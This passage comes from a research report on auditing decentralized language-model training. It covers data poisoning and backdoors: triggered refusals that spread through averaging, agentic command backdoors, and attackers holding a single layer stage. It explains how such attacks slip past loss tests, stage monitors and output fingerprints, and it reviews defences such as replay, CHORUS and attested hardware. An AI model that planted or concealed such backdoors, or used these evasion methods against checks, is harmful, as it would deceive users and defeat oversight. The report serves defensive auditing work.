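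There is evidence that this screening works against the problems it was designed for. In simulations, a participant that processed twice as much text earned a clearly higher rating, and one that had fallen three rounds behind soon dropped in the ratings. But Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious participant might go undetected, or might send one damaging update before its rating falls. Sampling increases the second risk. The first run averaged 15 updates per round but measured the loss for only five participants, so at least ten updates went into the model based on their senders' earlier ratings.

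### What a lower loss can hide

A little calculus shows why the loss test can miss a backdoor. For a small step, the score is approximately β g·Δ, where g is the gradient of the loss on the test batch and the dot product measures how far the update points in the direction that reduces that loss. Suppose an update is the sum of an honest part and a hidden part:

$$\text{score} \approx \beta\, g\cdot\Delta_{\text{honest}} + \beta\, g\cdot\Delta_{\text{hidden}}$$

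If the hidden part affects only text that contains a trigger, and the batch doesn't contain the trigger, the second term is close to zero and the update scores about as well as one without the hidden part. The batch is unlikely to contain a rare trigger. If one web passage in a million includes it and the validator tests 1,000 passages, the chance that at least one of them includes it is about 0.1%.

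The other checks don't close this gap. Comparing assigned with random text can show that a participant used its assigned text, but not that it used nothing else. Gauntlet encourages participants to process additional data, because that usually produces better updates. In the first half of the 1.2-billion-weight run, the model learned faster than a conventionally trained baseline. Lidin and colleagues take this as a sign that participants were using more data or tuning their settings, though they could not measure how much data each one used. The long-running rating favours anyone who does good work for a long time, including a patient attacker. Scaling limits the size of an update but not its direction.

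This doesn't mean anyone planted a backdoor in Covenant-72B. A hidden change small enough not to affect the score might also be too weak to survive averaging with up to 19 other updates and thousands of later rounds. The simulations of Gauntlet tested for low effort and poor synchronization, not for backdoors, so an auditor can't use them to estimate how many backdoors would get through.

Before today's decentralized runs, researchers first studied this worry in federated learning, in which phones or institutions train a shared model on private data and send updates to a central server. In 2020, Wang and colleagues argued that backdoors in such systems are hard to detect.

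### Poison that honest participants pass on

If the shared training text is already poisoned, an attacker doesn't have to join the run. Honest participants will train the backdoor into the model, and Gauntlet will give a lower score to anyone who skips the poisoned text.

Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. As noted earlier, about 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size, but 100 were too few. For the largest model, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens. Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model, gave a similar result. The number of poisoned examples needed to make an 8-billion-weight model comply with harmful requests hardly changed when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

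Each Covenant-72B participant trained on 5,760 passages per round, so 250 documents would be about 4% of one participant's work in a round. The comparison is rough, because averaging dilutes each participant's update and Souly and colleagues scattered their documents throughout training. But it suggests that a participant who substituted its own text would not need to substitute much.

Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, though, and Souly and colleagues measured it before any post-training. They left open whether such backdoors survive post-training and whether more complex ones need more poisoned documents. Hu, Hu and colleagues studied both questions in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026). They trained models of up to 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then used clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer.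 The backdoor made the agent run an attacker's command.

The backdoor survived, and with a trigger that resembles ordinary text, the largest model produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of the test prompts. At the same poisoning rate, the figure was 51.9% for a model with 1.7 billion weights and 13.1% for one with 0.6 billion. Nobody knows whether this trend continues up to 72 billion weights. Ordinary capability tests did not reveal the poisoning, since the poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks and a clean one scored 58.3%.

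These results also limit what an auditor can conclude from the 250-document figure. A poison rate of 0.1% meant about 500,000 poisoned documents. In a single run with 2,500 poisoned documents and a rarer trigger, the success rate was 1.4%, even with 32 attempts per prompt. So a small, nearly constant number of documents is enough for a simple behaviour measured straight after pre-training, but a complex behaviour that has to survive post-training seems to need many more to work reliably. Neither study tested a triggered refusal, which is about as simple as producing gibberish but would also have to survive post-training.

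Poisoning web training data looks feasible. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimate that text planted on a web page has about a 0.13% chance of ending up in a finished training set. To get 250 documents in, an attacker would have to plant text on between 100,000 and a million pages, which they consider achievable with automation. All of DCLM, the source of most of Covenant-72B's text, comes from the web archive they studied. But DCLM dates from 2024 and can contain only text planted by then, so a run that uses newly collected pages is more exposed.

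### When a participant holds only some of the layers

When each participant holds only a slice of the model, nobody controls the whole. Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) tested whether this is safer in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*. They split a 1-billion-weight model into four stages and fine-tuned it on conversations about finance. The attacker held the second stage and saw neither the users' text nor the model's answers.

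That was enough to plant a backdoor that made the model answer dangerous requests when the prompt contained a trigger. The trigger cut the share of safe responses to such requests from 80% to 6%. The loss on held-out finance text hardly changed, so a coordinator monitoring the loss would have seen nothing wrong. The researchers then gave the finished model additional safety training, and the backdoor still worked on more than 60% of the dangerous requests. Safety training did remove a cruder version of the attack.

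The experiment used one small model and one dataset, and the attacker knew the base model and which layers it held. Each stage also had a single owner. In Orion-100B, three machines shared each stage, which might weaken such an attack or let someone detect it by comparing the machines' weights. The backdoor removed refusals, but a censor would want to add them. Still, the experiment shows auditors that a participant can change the whole model's behavior without seeing any of its text.

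The leading defence for models split by layers monitors the numbers that pass between stages. *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which extra computers called verifiers sit between the stages and keep a running average of the signals going forward and the corrections coming back. The verifiers compare each machine's output with that average using four measures. An output that strays too far counts as a violation. A machine is banned after five violations, or immediately if its output is extreme.

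SENTINEL performs well against sabotage. In tests with a 0.6-billion-weight model on 128 machines, attacks raised the final loss from 3.8 to as much as 11.8 without verifiers, but did almost no damage with them. In the largest test, with 4 billion weights and 176 machines, SENTINEL caught 68.6% of the attackers, and about 95% of the machines it flagged were attackers. The final loss was 3.71, compared with 3.67 without an attack.

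The attackers it missed tended to raise the loss only slightly. Some kinds of tampering escaped detection completely but raised the loss only to between 3.9 and 4.0. Dolatabadi and colleagues also prove that an attacker who stays below the detection threshold can move training only a limited distance from where it would otherwise settle. These results are reassuring for someone who wants a working model, but much less so for someone worried about censorship, because a good backdoor barely affects the loss. Dolatabadi and colleagues list backdoors among the remaining threats.

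SENTINEL also requires a lot of trust for a system meant for strangers. The verifiers and the machines that hold the first and last layers must be trustworthy, and there must be no attackers during roughly the first 1,000 training steps. More than half of the machines at every stage must be honest. Orion-100B had three machines per stage, so two dishonest machines in the same stage would have violated this requirement. If five of that run's 48 machines had been dishonest and the coordinator had placed them at random, the chance of at least two sharing a stage would have been about 38%.

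### A planted refusal that spreads

In *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning*, Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) report the closest experiment to planted censorship. They simulated 16 participants fine-tuning a shared model without a coordinator, as hospitals or banks might do if they couldn't pool their records. Each participant trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a frozen base model, and averaged it with those of three neighbours after every round. One participant trained its adapter to make the model refuse any request containing a secret word.

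The other 15 participants never trained on a poisoned example, but their models picked up the refusal through averaging and passed it on to their neighbours. After 24 rounds, the worst-affected honest participant's model refused 78% of requests containing the word, averaged over three runs, compared with 5% in a run without an attacker. With another base model, one honest participant's model refused every such request by the end of a run.

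The honest models behaved almost normally for roughly the first 12 rounds, and then their refusals rose steeply. An auditor who tested them halfway through, even with the right word, could have concluded that nothing was wrong. Users may also mistake the refusals for ordinary caution, since assistants often decline requests for legitimate reasons.

The secret word was invented, so no user would type it by accident. A censor would more likely choose the name of a person or event, or a topic that can be expressed in many ways. Biswas and colleagues didn't test whether such a trigger would spread as easily. They also studied fine-tuning of models with 7 and 8 billion weights, not pre-training. Each participant had only three neighbours, so the attacker's adapter made up a quarter of each neighbour's average, compared with a twentieth for one participant in a full Covenant-72B round.

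### Testing updates by how they behave

Biswas and colleagues propose a defence, CHORUS, that addresses the weakness of a loss test. Before averaging in a neighbour's adapter, each participant loads it, asks it questions and looks for signs of a backdoor, which doesn't require knowing the attacker's trigger.

One test relies on language models' tendency to imitate examples in their prompts. The receiver picks an arbitrary word and shows the adapter a few sample questions and answers, including a refusal to answer a question containing that word. It then asks a new, harmless question containing the same word. An adapter that has learned to refuse on a trigger is far more likely than a clean one to copy the refusal, even though the word is not its trigger. If the adapter refuses more than a quarter of 30 such questions, the receiver flags it. Everyone who received the adapter then votes, and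 it is rejected if a majority flagged it.

CHORUS also looks for a refusal sentence that the adapter has memorized. Receivers collect phrases that the adapter tends to produce and measure how much more likely each phrase becomes when the prompt contains it as an example. Seeing an unfamiliar sentence makes a model much more likely to repeat it, but it makes little difference if the model has already learned the sentence by heart. The receiver compares the effect on the neighbour's adapter with the effect on its own:

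$$r = \frac{\text{gain in the neighbour's adapter}}{\text{gain in the receiver's own adapter}}$$

It rejects the adapter if r is below 0.1 for any phrase. In the experiments, r was at most 0.024 for attackers and at least 0.110 for honest participants. The threshold separated the two groups cleanly, although 0.110 is only slightly above it.

Together, the two tests caught all of the attacker's updates in the main setting, compared with about 90% for the imitation test alone and about 92% for the memorization test alone. The imitation test is strongest early and weakens as the backdoor becomes established, while the memorization test needs a few rounds to collect phrases. Across two models and two datasets, CHORUS reduced the refusal rate among the attacker's neighbours from 48–63% to at most 2.2%, about the same as a defence that knows who the attacker is. It rejected at most 4.7% of honest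 updates. An earlier method, adapted to the same setting, rejected more than a third of honest updates and missed up to a quarter of the attacker's.

Biswas and colleagues also tested an attacker trained specifically to pass the imitation test. It passed by round 15, but the memorization test still caught it. This is better evidence than exists for most defences, though it comes from a single run, and the attacker had not prepared for both tests.

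CHORUS is good at detecting fixed refusals. It recognizes refusals by a list of 18 phrases, such as "I cannot", and the memorization test depends on the attacker using the same wording each time. A backdoor that makes a model leave out a massacre, or blame the victims in fluent and varied prose, would be hard for these tests to detect. So CHORUS could support the claim that no participant planted a triggered refusal, but not the claims about steering.

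It would also be hard to use in pre-training. A model that is still learning to continue web text doesn't reliably answer questions, so its refusals would mean little. Screening also made the simulated runs take three to four times as long, which is another obstacle.

When participants train by reinforcement learning, they may share the answers their models generate instead of weights or updates, so screening has to examine those answers. *Hail to the Thief* (2025) presents attacks on this kind of training that use only malicious answers, along with two defences that stop up to 100% of them. The exception is an attack that uses very long answers to waste participants' time, because these are hard to distinguish from honest long answers unless the task has a length limit. Screening answers will matter more if projects carry out plans such as Covenant AI's to decentralize post-training.

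### Who makes up the majority

CHORUS assumes that most of each participant's neighbours are honest, so four sites that all exchange weights with one another could tolerate one dishonest site. Biswas and colleagues tested up to three attackers among the 16 participants, but placed them so that no honest participant had more than one as a neighbour. The assumption is reasonable for a group of known institutions, such as Tapestry's, and people can investigate if it seems to have failed.

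An attacker can buy a majority in a permissionless run. At Cruz's estimate of $50 an hour per machine, occupying 11 of Covenant-72B's 20 places would have cost about $550 an hour, or just under $1 million over the roughly 73 days that 5,000 rounds take. The network would have paid some of this back for useful training. Gauntlet's payment formula favours one strong participant over several weak ones, which discourages people from splitting a machine's work among many identities to earn more. It does little to deter someone who can afford many strong machines and isn't trying to make a profit.

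An auditor who arrives after the run can't repeat the live screening unless the coordinator has kept the updates. For Covenant-72B, each compressed update is about 2 gigabytes, so all the accepted ones would take up roughly 170 terabytes, which is large but practical to store. The auditor could then score old updates on new tests. If a later search of the finished weights found a trigger, the auditor could also look for the participants whose updates had strengthened the model's response to it. Subtracting those updates wouldn't reliably repair the model, because everyone's later work built on them. The auditor could also replay individual training steps and compare the results with the stored updates, which is a more direct way to check whether a participant did the training it declared.

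## Verifying that the declared training took place

A training step is a calculation that anyone with the same starting weights, text, code and settings can repeat. If the result differs from the one a participant submitted, the participant probably did something other than the declared training. This check, called replay, can catch what a loss test misses, because an update with a hidden part differs from one produced by the declared training even when both lower the loss equally.

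Replaying a whole run would take as much compute as the original training. Practical methods therefore replay a small random sample, and they must prevent a cheat from predicting the sample or altering the training record afterwards. Covenant-72B apparently did not use such a method, since Lidin and colleagues describe scoring by loss but no replay in their report. There would be little to replay for Teutonic-I, because contestants could train on any data without declaring it.

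### Commit, seal, sample, replay

*ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a procedure for a client who pays an untrusted company to fine-tune a model. The two sides first publish hashes that fix the training recipe, including the base model, data and settings. During training, the company hashes the result of every step, includes the previous hash in each new one, and saves the full training state at regular intervals. At the end it hands over the last hash, which fixes the whole sequence because changing any earlier record would change that hash too.

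A random draw selects the steps to check only after the training has been recorded, because a company that knew the selection earlier could do just those steps honestly. For the same reason, the design takes its random numbers from a public broadcast that neither side controls, although the prototype generated its own. For each selected step, the auditor loads the last state saved before it, trains forward from there and compares the result with the record.

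Hashing the record stops the company from changing it once the company knows the sample. The replay then tests the record, which is necessary because a company can hash invented numbers as easily as real ones. An auditor can still miss a false step. The company can do all the later steps correctly from the altered weights, and an auditor who replays only those steps will find nothing wrong.

Replay requires more than the weights. AdamW, the optimizer that Covenant-72B's participants used, keeps two running averages for every weight, and the result also depends on the position in the data and any random numbers. Each participant also kept its own store of the update values that compression had left out. At four bytes per number, the averages and that store would take up about 860 gigabytes per participant, compared with about 2 gigabytes for the compressed update. An archive of updates would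 lack this state, so it would not be enough for replay. Participants could submit a hash of their full state each round and keep the state itself for a few rounds, in case the random draw selects them.

### Why honest replays disagree

Comparing hashes is not enough, because different chips can add the same numbers in different orders. Chips round after each addition, so the order can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If the machine adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 100.8, which rounds to 101.

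Graphics chips split long sums among many parallel threads, and different chips split them differently, which produces tiny differences in the results. A single different digit changes the whole hash, so an honest participant could appear to have cheated.

One remedy is to fix the order of addition. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) presents a library from the company Gensyn that calculates the entries of a matrix in parallel but adds the terms of each entry in a set sequence. Different chips then produce identical results, but more slowly. Training a Llama model with 1 billion weights took 67% longer on an A100 chip and 374% longer on a T4, which has less memory. The library handles only 32-bit numbers on a single chip, whereas large models usually train on many chips at lower precision.

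Exact replay causes much less slowdown when both sides use the same hardware. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) puts the slowdown at 1.6% to 8.2% for a 7-billion-weight model on eight H100 chips. Xia and colleagues reproduced 2,100 fine-tuning steps exactly, using 16-bit numbers and models of 7 to 14 billion weights. These results are encouraging for a run like Covenant-72B, because an auditor could rent the same type of chip that participants had to use.

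The other remedy is to accept small differences. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured how far gradients differed when honest training ran on ten graphics chips, and used the measurements to set a limit. Applied to other data, settings and chips, this limit wrongly rejected 0.055% of honest work on average and 1.1% in the worst case. *TAO* (Yao and colleagues, 2025) set a separate tolerance for each operation inside the model, which makes errors less likely to go unnoticed in a total.

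Any tolerance leaves some room for cheating, so Su and colleagues tested an attacker who knew the tolerance, stayed within it, and tried to change selected model behaviour. The attack never succeeded against their method in the settings they tested, but it succeeded in at least one setting against each of three older methods, including proof-of-learning, the best-known early attempt to verify training.

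In proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, the trainer saved regular checkpoints. The verifier reran the stretches of training with the largest weight changes and measured the distance between the resulting weights and the saved ones. In 2023, all of the method's inventors co-wrote a paper with Fang that called it "more broken than you think". Checking the largest changes is a poor way to look for backdoors, which tend to alter the weights only slightly, as Seddik, Souihi and colleagues point out in *Pots* (2025). A single distance can also hide a change concentrated in a few weights. Later designs therefore rely more on randomly selected stretches and finer comparisons.

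### Recording every step

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) moves the replay onto the trainer's own machine. A program runs beside the training code and records hashes of the text batch and the optimizer's state at every update, along with fingerprints of the weights before and after. After recording an update, the program chooses at random whether to replay it immediately. It replayed 1% of updates in the tests. The program produces a signed chain of records that a verifier can check on one ordinary processor core.

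Processing every weight in full at each update would be slow, so the program multiplies each block of weights by fixed random directions and hashes the much smaller result. A change to the weights that left this fingerprint the same would have to alter many weights at once, so a spot check of individual weights would likely catch it. Liu and Sharma tried to alter a 100-million-weight model without disturbing its fingerprint, but the fingerprint revealed the change in every attempt shown in their plots.

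The system was tested on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. Training the largest took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory as training it without the system. These measurements come from two H100 chips that spent part of their time waiting for each other. Some of the recording happened during those waits, so the slowdown could be larger on other setups.

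The records include short hashes of every stretch of text above a set length, so a verifier can check whether a particular passage was used in training. An auditor assessing a claim about censorship could, for example, check that the model was trained on the published dataset's pages about a massacre, provided the wording matches exactly.

The recording program is the weak point because its user owns the machine and may want to cheat. Liu and Sharma scramble the part that signs the records, and assume that a trainer can't forge its behaviour or alter it unnoticed. That assumption may be reasonable for their public leaderboard of research models, but in a permissionless run it would have to hold for every participant, including one with the money and time to reverse-engineer the program. A zero-knowledge system, described below, could replace the scrambled program but would require more computation.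 Secure chips are another possibility.

Seddik and colleagues speed up replay by repeating only part of each training step. In their method, Proof-of-Training-Steps, the auditor freezes the model's early layers, retrains the last layer or last few layers on the declared batch, and measures how far the result is from the trainer's. This can take as little as a third of the time of a full step. When a tenth of the batch was poisoned, checking only the output layer revealed the attack in most of the models they tried. For Llama 3.2 1B, this check revealed the attack only when half the batch was poisoned, though checking a few more layers improved detection.

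These are very high poisoning rates. A Covenant-72B participant processed 192 passages per step, so one poisoned passage would be about 0.5% of the batch, a twentieth of the lowest rate that Seddik and colleagues tested. They fine-tuned models with only 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights and assumed that the trainer and auditor had identical hardware. Detection also weakened when the auditor checked up to four steps at once, because errors build up while the early layers stay frozen. Covenant participants reported after every 30 steps, so the method would need a different reporting schedule. It would also need evidence that it works at much lower poisoning rates.

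### Letting a referee settle disputes

Another approach is to give the same job to two or more participants and investigate only if their answers differ. In Arun and colleagues' Verde, each trainer submits a hash of its final state, and the referee accepts the result if the hashes match. If they don't, the trainers submit hashes from points along the way, and the referee finds the interval in which they first disagree. The trainers then rerun that interval with more closely spaced hashes, and the process repeats until the disagreement is narrowed to one step. If each round divides the remaining steps into 100 intervals, three rounds can find one step in a million.

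The trainers then compare hashes for the individual operations within that step. The referee repeats only the first operation on which they disagree, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. A referee who lacks the resources to train the model can therefore still judge between the trainers. The method depends on exact reproducibility, so Verde needs the slower fixed-order arithmetic.

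The referee is guaranteed to accept the honest result if at least one trainer is honest. But if all the trainers submit the same false result, there is no dispute for the referee to examine. In a permissionless network, one person may run two trainers under different identities, so someone has to assign the duplicate work in a way that makes it unlikely that the same person receives both copies. Arun and colleagues say the method needs a large pool of trainers who are unlikely to collude or to depend on the same data centre.

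Duplication also uses a lot of hardware. Dolatabadi and colleagues point out that in a network of 320 machines, 160 would only repeat the work of the others. Su and colleagues avoid this by having a committee replay random intervals of the training, which adds 14.3% to the computation in their main example. But they must assume that most of the committee is honest. They also rely on trainers losing a deposit if caught cheating, which deters people who want to save money but may not deter a government that wants to plant a refusal in the model.

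### Proofs without replay

A zero-knowledge proof is a short piece of mathematical evidence that a calculation was done correctly. Anyone can check it quickly, without repeating the calculation or seeing the private data that went into it. In principle this is the ideal form of verification, because it doesn't require an honest majority, a sealed program or a second trainer. But Arun and colleagues estimate that producing the proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computing as the calculation itself.

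*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier system needed 882 seconds to prove one training step for an image-recognition network with 10.1 million weights. Covenant-72B has about 7,000 times as many. Proofs are faster when training changes only a small adapter. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports about 17 to 31 seconds per step of 2,048 tokens, depending on the size of the adapter. Even at 17 seconds, the rate for an adapter rather than a whole model, proving the 5,760 passages in one Covenant contribution would take 27 hours, compared with 20 minutes to train on them.

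Liang and colleagues describe a way for a trainer to prove how well its finished weights predict text chosen by an auditor. The trainer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the text, so it can't tune the model to the test. The main calculations take 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights. But the proof doesn't show how the trainer obtained the weights. It is mainly useful when the weights are secret, since anyone can download an open model and run the test directly.

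Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues believe that proofs of full-scale training are possible. Existing systems mostly prove a simplified, whole-number version of the calculation. Their design would instead check the chip's actual arithmetic at sampled points, against hashes committed during training and a record of network traffic. They estimate that this would add an overhead of about 2% to 10% to training, excluding proof generation. An earlier estimate put the overhead at a factor of around 500,000.

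The design is still a blueprint with thirteen open problems, and its designers expect a working demonstration to take about 36 months. It doesn't yet cover training across several data centres. A decentralized run, with every participant at a different site, would need a further extension.

The table compares the methods that check training itself.

| Method | Added cost | Largest test | What the auditor has to trust |
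|---|---|---|---|
| Training Witnesses (Liu and Sharma) | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | Training with 2 billion weights | A sealed program on the trainer's machine |
| Proof-of-Training-Steps (Seddik and colleagues) | At best, a third of a training step for each step checked | Fine-tuning with 1.5 billion weights | Identical hardware and a distance threshold |
| Replay by committee (Su and colleagues) | 14.3% more computation | Fine-tuning of language and image models | An honest majority and an honestly set tolerance |
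| Refereed disputes (Arun and colleagues) | At least double, plus slower arithmetic | Arithmetic tested in fine-tuning with 8 billion weights | At least one honest trainer |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a full training step (Liang and colleagues, on an earlier system) | 882 seconds per step | 10.1 million weights | The cryptography |

Replay by independent auditors on matching chips looks like the most practical way to verify a permissionless run today. It needs no new cryptography, and published tests of exact replay have covered models with up to 14 billion weights, though only for fine-tuning. Nobody in these studies has replayed contributions from a run as large as Covenant-72B.

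### Checking who wrote the text

In reinforcement learning, participants use the current model to write answers, a program scores them, and a trainer updates the weights to favour the better ones. A participant could save money by using a smaller model, or influence the training by giving the model secret instructions. The verifier therefore needs to check that each answer came from the declared model and prompt.

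*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) checks whether a participant used the declared model to write a text. As the model writes, the participant records the 128 largest values in its last hidden layer once every 32 tokens and compresses them into 258 bytes. The verifier then runs the declared model over the finished text and compares the values, allowing for small differences between chips. This is fast because a model can read a whole text at once but has to write it one token at a time. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that a similar check takes about 1% of the computation needed to write the text.

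In Ong and colleagues' tests, the method told models and prompts apart without error. One altered prompt told the model to avoid talking about homelessness and poverty, which is a simple form of censorship. With that prompt, at least 74 of the 128 values failed to match. The limit was 38, and unaltered runs on different chips and software had at most 28 mismatches. But small prompt changes and light fine-tuning are harder to detect, and they might be enough for a censor.

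*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a real decentralized run that used this method. Its verifiers check answers up to 100 times faster than participants write them. They can also check a random sample instead of every answer, with rewards for valid work and penalties for invalid work.

A matching fingerprint shows that the declared model processed the text, but another model may have written it. Templar Research's *grail-v0* describes participants who exploited this gap in a live network. Some wrote answers with a smaller model and used the declared model only to produce the fingerprints. Others changed the first few words of an answer to give away the solution. Both methods passed the check, even though the chance of guessing a valid set of fingerprints was less than 1 in 10⁴⁴.

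Templar Research responded by also checking how probable each token was according to the declared model. Text from a smaller model tends to contain more tokens that the larger declared model would rarely produce. Since honest answers sometimes contain unusual tokens too, the network bans a participant only when many of its sampled answers fail. This is sensible for catching people who cut costs, but someone who alters only a few answers could avoid a ban. Neither check can detect whether a participant generated several answers and submitted the one it preferred.

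The network also trains on answers before it has finished checking them, which can let bad text in for about six minutes. Templar Research reports that this did not destabilize training, but stable training doesn't rule out a backdoor. One central trainer updates the weights, so an auditor would still have to replay its steps to know that it used only the approved answers.

Verifiers also need checking, because when nearly all work is honest, a lazy verifier can approve everything and usually be right. VeriLLM requires each verifier to submit randomly selected internal values that it could obtain only by running the model. It also gives writing and checking jobs the same format, so participants can't tell which they have received. A dispute can go to a new group of verifiers, but the system still assumes most verifiers in the whole network are honest. Auditors who replay training steps for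 pay would need similar supervision.

### How much replay is enough

Suppose an auditor replays a random share p of all contributions, and k contributions are false. If replay always exposes a false contribution, the chance of catching at least one is:

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

In each round of Covenant-72B's training, a participant trained for 30 steps of 192 sequences each, with 2,048 tokens per sequence, or about 11.8 million tokens in total. The main training phase used 1.09 trillion tokens, which works out to about 92,000 contributions.

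| False contributions | Chance of catching at least one, 1% replayed | Chance of catching at least one, 10% replayed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% |
| 30 | 26% | 96% |
| 100 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 300 | 95% | over 99.9% |

Replaying 1% of the contributions would take about 310 machine-hours, since each represents 20 minutes of training. Cruz estimates that a suitable machine costs $50 an hour, so this would cost roughly $15,000, plus the cost of storing and moving the saved states. Replaying 10% would cost about $150,000. If only one contribution were false, the auditor would have to replay 95% of them to have a 95% chance of catching it, which would cost almost $1.5 million.

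Checking a 1% sample is therefore an efficient way to catch a participant who cheats regularly. If a participant submitted 300 false contributions, only about 0.3% of the total, the auditor would probably catch at least one and could then replay everything else that participant had submitted. The auditor would almost certainly miss a participant who cheated only once.

How well checking a sample of contributions protects a model depends on how few false ones can do lasting harm. The finding that about 250 poisoned documents can compromise models of very different sizes is a reason for concern. If an attacker put one such document in each of 250 contributions, checking 1% of all contributions would catch at least one of them 92% of the time. If the attacker put all 250 documents in a single contribution, the chance would fall to 1%. Liu and Sharma report that replaying 1% of updates detects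 poisoning with near certainty, but they spread the false data evenly through the run, which makes it easier to catch.

Nobody has shown that one or a few contributions could plant a lasting backdoor in a run like Covenant-72B, where averaging and later training might erase it. It would help auditors decide how much of the training to replay if researchers put the same poison into one, ten or a hundred contributions to a smaller decentralized run and compared the results.

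Auditors could also concentrate on contributions that look suspicious. Xia and colleagues ranked steps by unusual changes in the loss and the size of the update. The most suspicious group contained 9 of 15 steps with an altered learning rate, but only 1 of 15 in which the trainer had skipped the update. Targeting suspicious steps cut audit time by 49% and 67% in two settings with altered learning rates, but took 38% longer than random selection for a set of five skipped updates that all fell outside the suspicious group. Since a careful attacker will try to look normal, a sensible audit would keep a large random sample and add suspicious steps to it.

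### When the recipe itself is the problem

If an auditor replayed every contribution to a permissionless run and all of them matched, that would be a major achievement, because the auditor would no longer have to worry about what thousands of anonymous updates contained. Only the people who chose the base model, data, code and settings would remain under suspicion, and their choices would be on record for others to examine.

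Training that follows the declared process can still produce a censored model. Xia and colleagues exclude declared harmful data from their scope, because replay confirms only that the training was done as agreed. If the declared web pages omit a massacre, neither the original model nor the replayed one will learn about it from them. If a chat dataset contains 500 polite refusals to discuss a particular strike, an auditor who repeats the training exactly will get the same refusals and record a match.

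## What attested hardware adds

Replay happens after a participant has done the work, and usually covers only a sample of it. With attested hardware, a chip in the participant's machine signs a statement of which software ran, so an auditor could have evidence about every contribution. But the participant owns the machine, and since autumn 2025 researchers have repeatedly shown that people with physical access to a server can forge these statements cheaply.

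### What the chip signs

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a sealed area of a processor. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory and blocks other software on the machine, including the operating system, from reading or changing it. On servers, the enclave usually holds a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Intel's version is called TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP.

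*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) explains how an enclave proves what it is running. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, which uses them to derive a private signing key. The manufacturer also publishes certificates for the matching public keys. When the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next before handing over control, from the firmware up to the application. These hashes are called measurements. The enclave also creates a new pair of keys for encrypted communication.

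A verifier sends the enclave a random number. The chip replies with a signed report containing the measurements, the enclave's new public key and the random number. The verifier checks that the signature traces back to the manufacturer, that the random number matches the one it sent (so the report isn't an old copy), and that every measurement matches software it has decided to trust. It sends private data only after these checks pass, over a channel tied to the key in the report.

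In plain words, the signed report amounts to this:

> A genuine chip of this type, running this firmware version, loaded software with these hashes, and that software holds the key to this channel.

An attestation report doesn't show what the software does. To find out, somebody has to read the source code, compile it and confirm that the compiled file's hash matches the one in the report. This requires a reproducible build, which produces an identical file every time. The report also doesn't show who has the machine or where it is. A developer at Ritual, a company building a blockchain that uses enclaves, describes this gap in *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* as a missing layer of attestation.

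### Graphics chips and the cost in speed

Most training computation happens on graphics chips, so the enclave has to include them. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how NVIDIA does this for two recent generations of data-centre chips. Each chip has a built-in key, runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, and produces its own attestation report. It must be paired with an Intel or AMD processor that supports enclaves. The processor and graphics chip encrypt the data they exchange, and programs can use the graphics chip only after attestation succeeds. In machines with eight Hopper chips, data passing between those chips is unencrypted, but Blackwell chips encrypt it. Intel offers a service that checks the processor and the graphics chips together (Intel, 2026).

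NVIDIA's current documentation describes three ways to deploy attested hardware, which differ in who has to be trusted. One is meant for AI laboratories with dedicated machines and still requires trusting the laboratory's administrators. It would be useless in a permissionless run, where participants administer their own machines. The other two isolate the work from the software that runs the machine.

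Each Covenant-72B participant needed eight B200s, which are Blackwell chips that support attestation. A similar run could therefore require attestation without requiring different graphics chips, although the main processors would also have to support it. *Validation of GPU Computation in Decentralized, Trustless Networks* (2025) notes that consumer graphics chips, the kind used in home computers, lack this feature.

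The slowdown from confidential computing depends mostly on how much data the chips exchange. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same machine with this protection on and off. Answering users' questions was about 1% to 3% slower with well-configured software, but 30% to 40% slower with some standard configurations. Training on eight B200s was 10% to 13% slower, entirely because of encrypting traffic between the chips. At that rate, a 20-minute Covenant round would take about 22 or 23 minutes.

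*Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a far larger slowdown. Training steps on four protected chips took 8.68 times as long on average as without protection, and 41.6 times as long for the language model GPT-2-XL. The training software sent many small messages, and the chips had to encrypt and check each one. Combining them into larger messages reduced the GPT-2-XL figure to 3.03 times. Asad and Grunseid's result is a better guide to a Covenant-sized machine because they used the same type and number of chips, but they tested only one machine.

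### Attesting every participant

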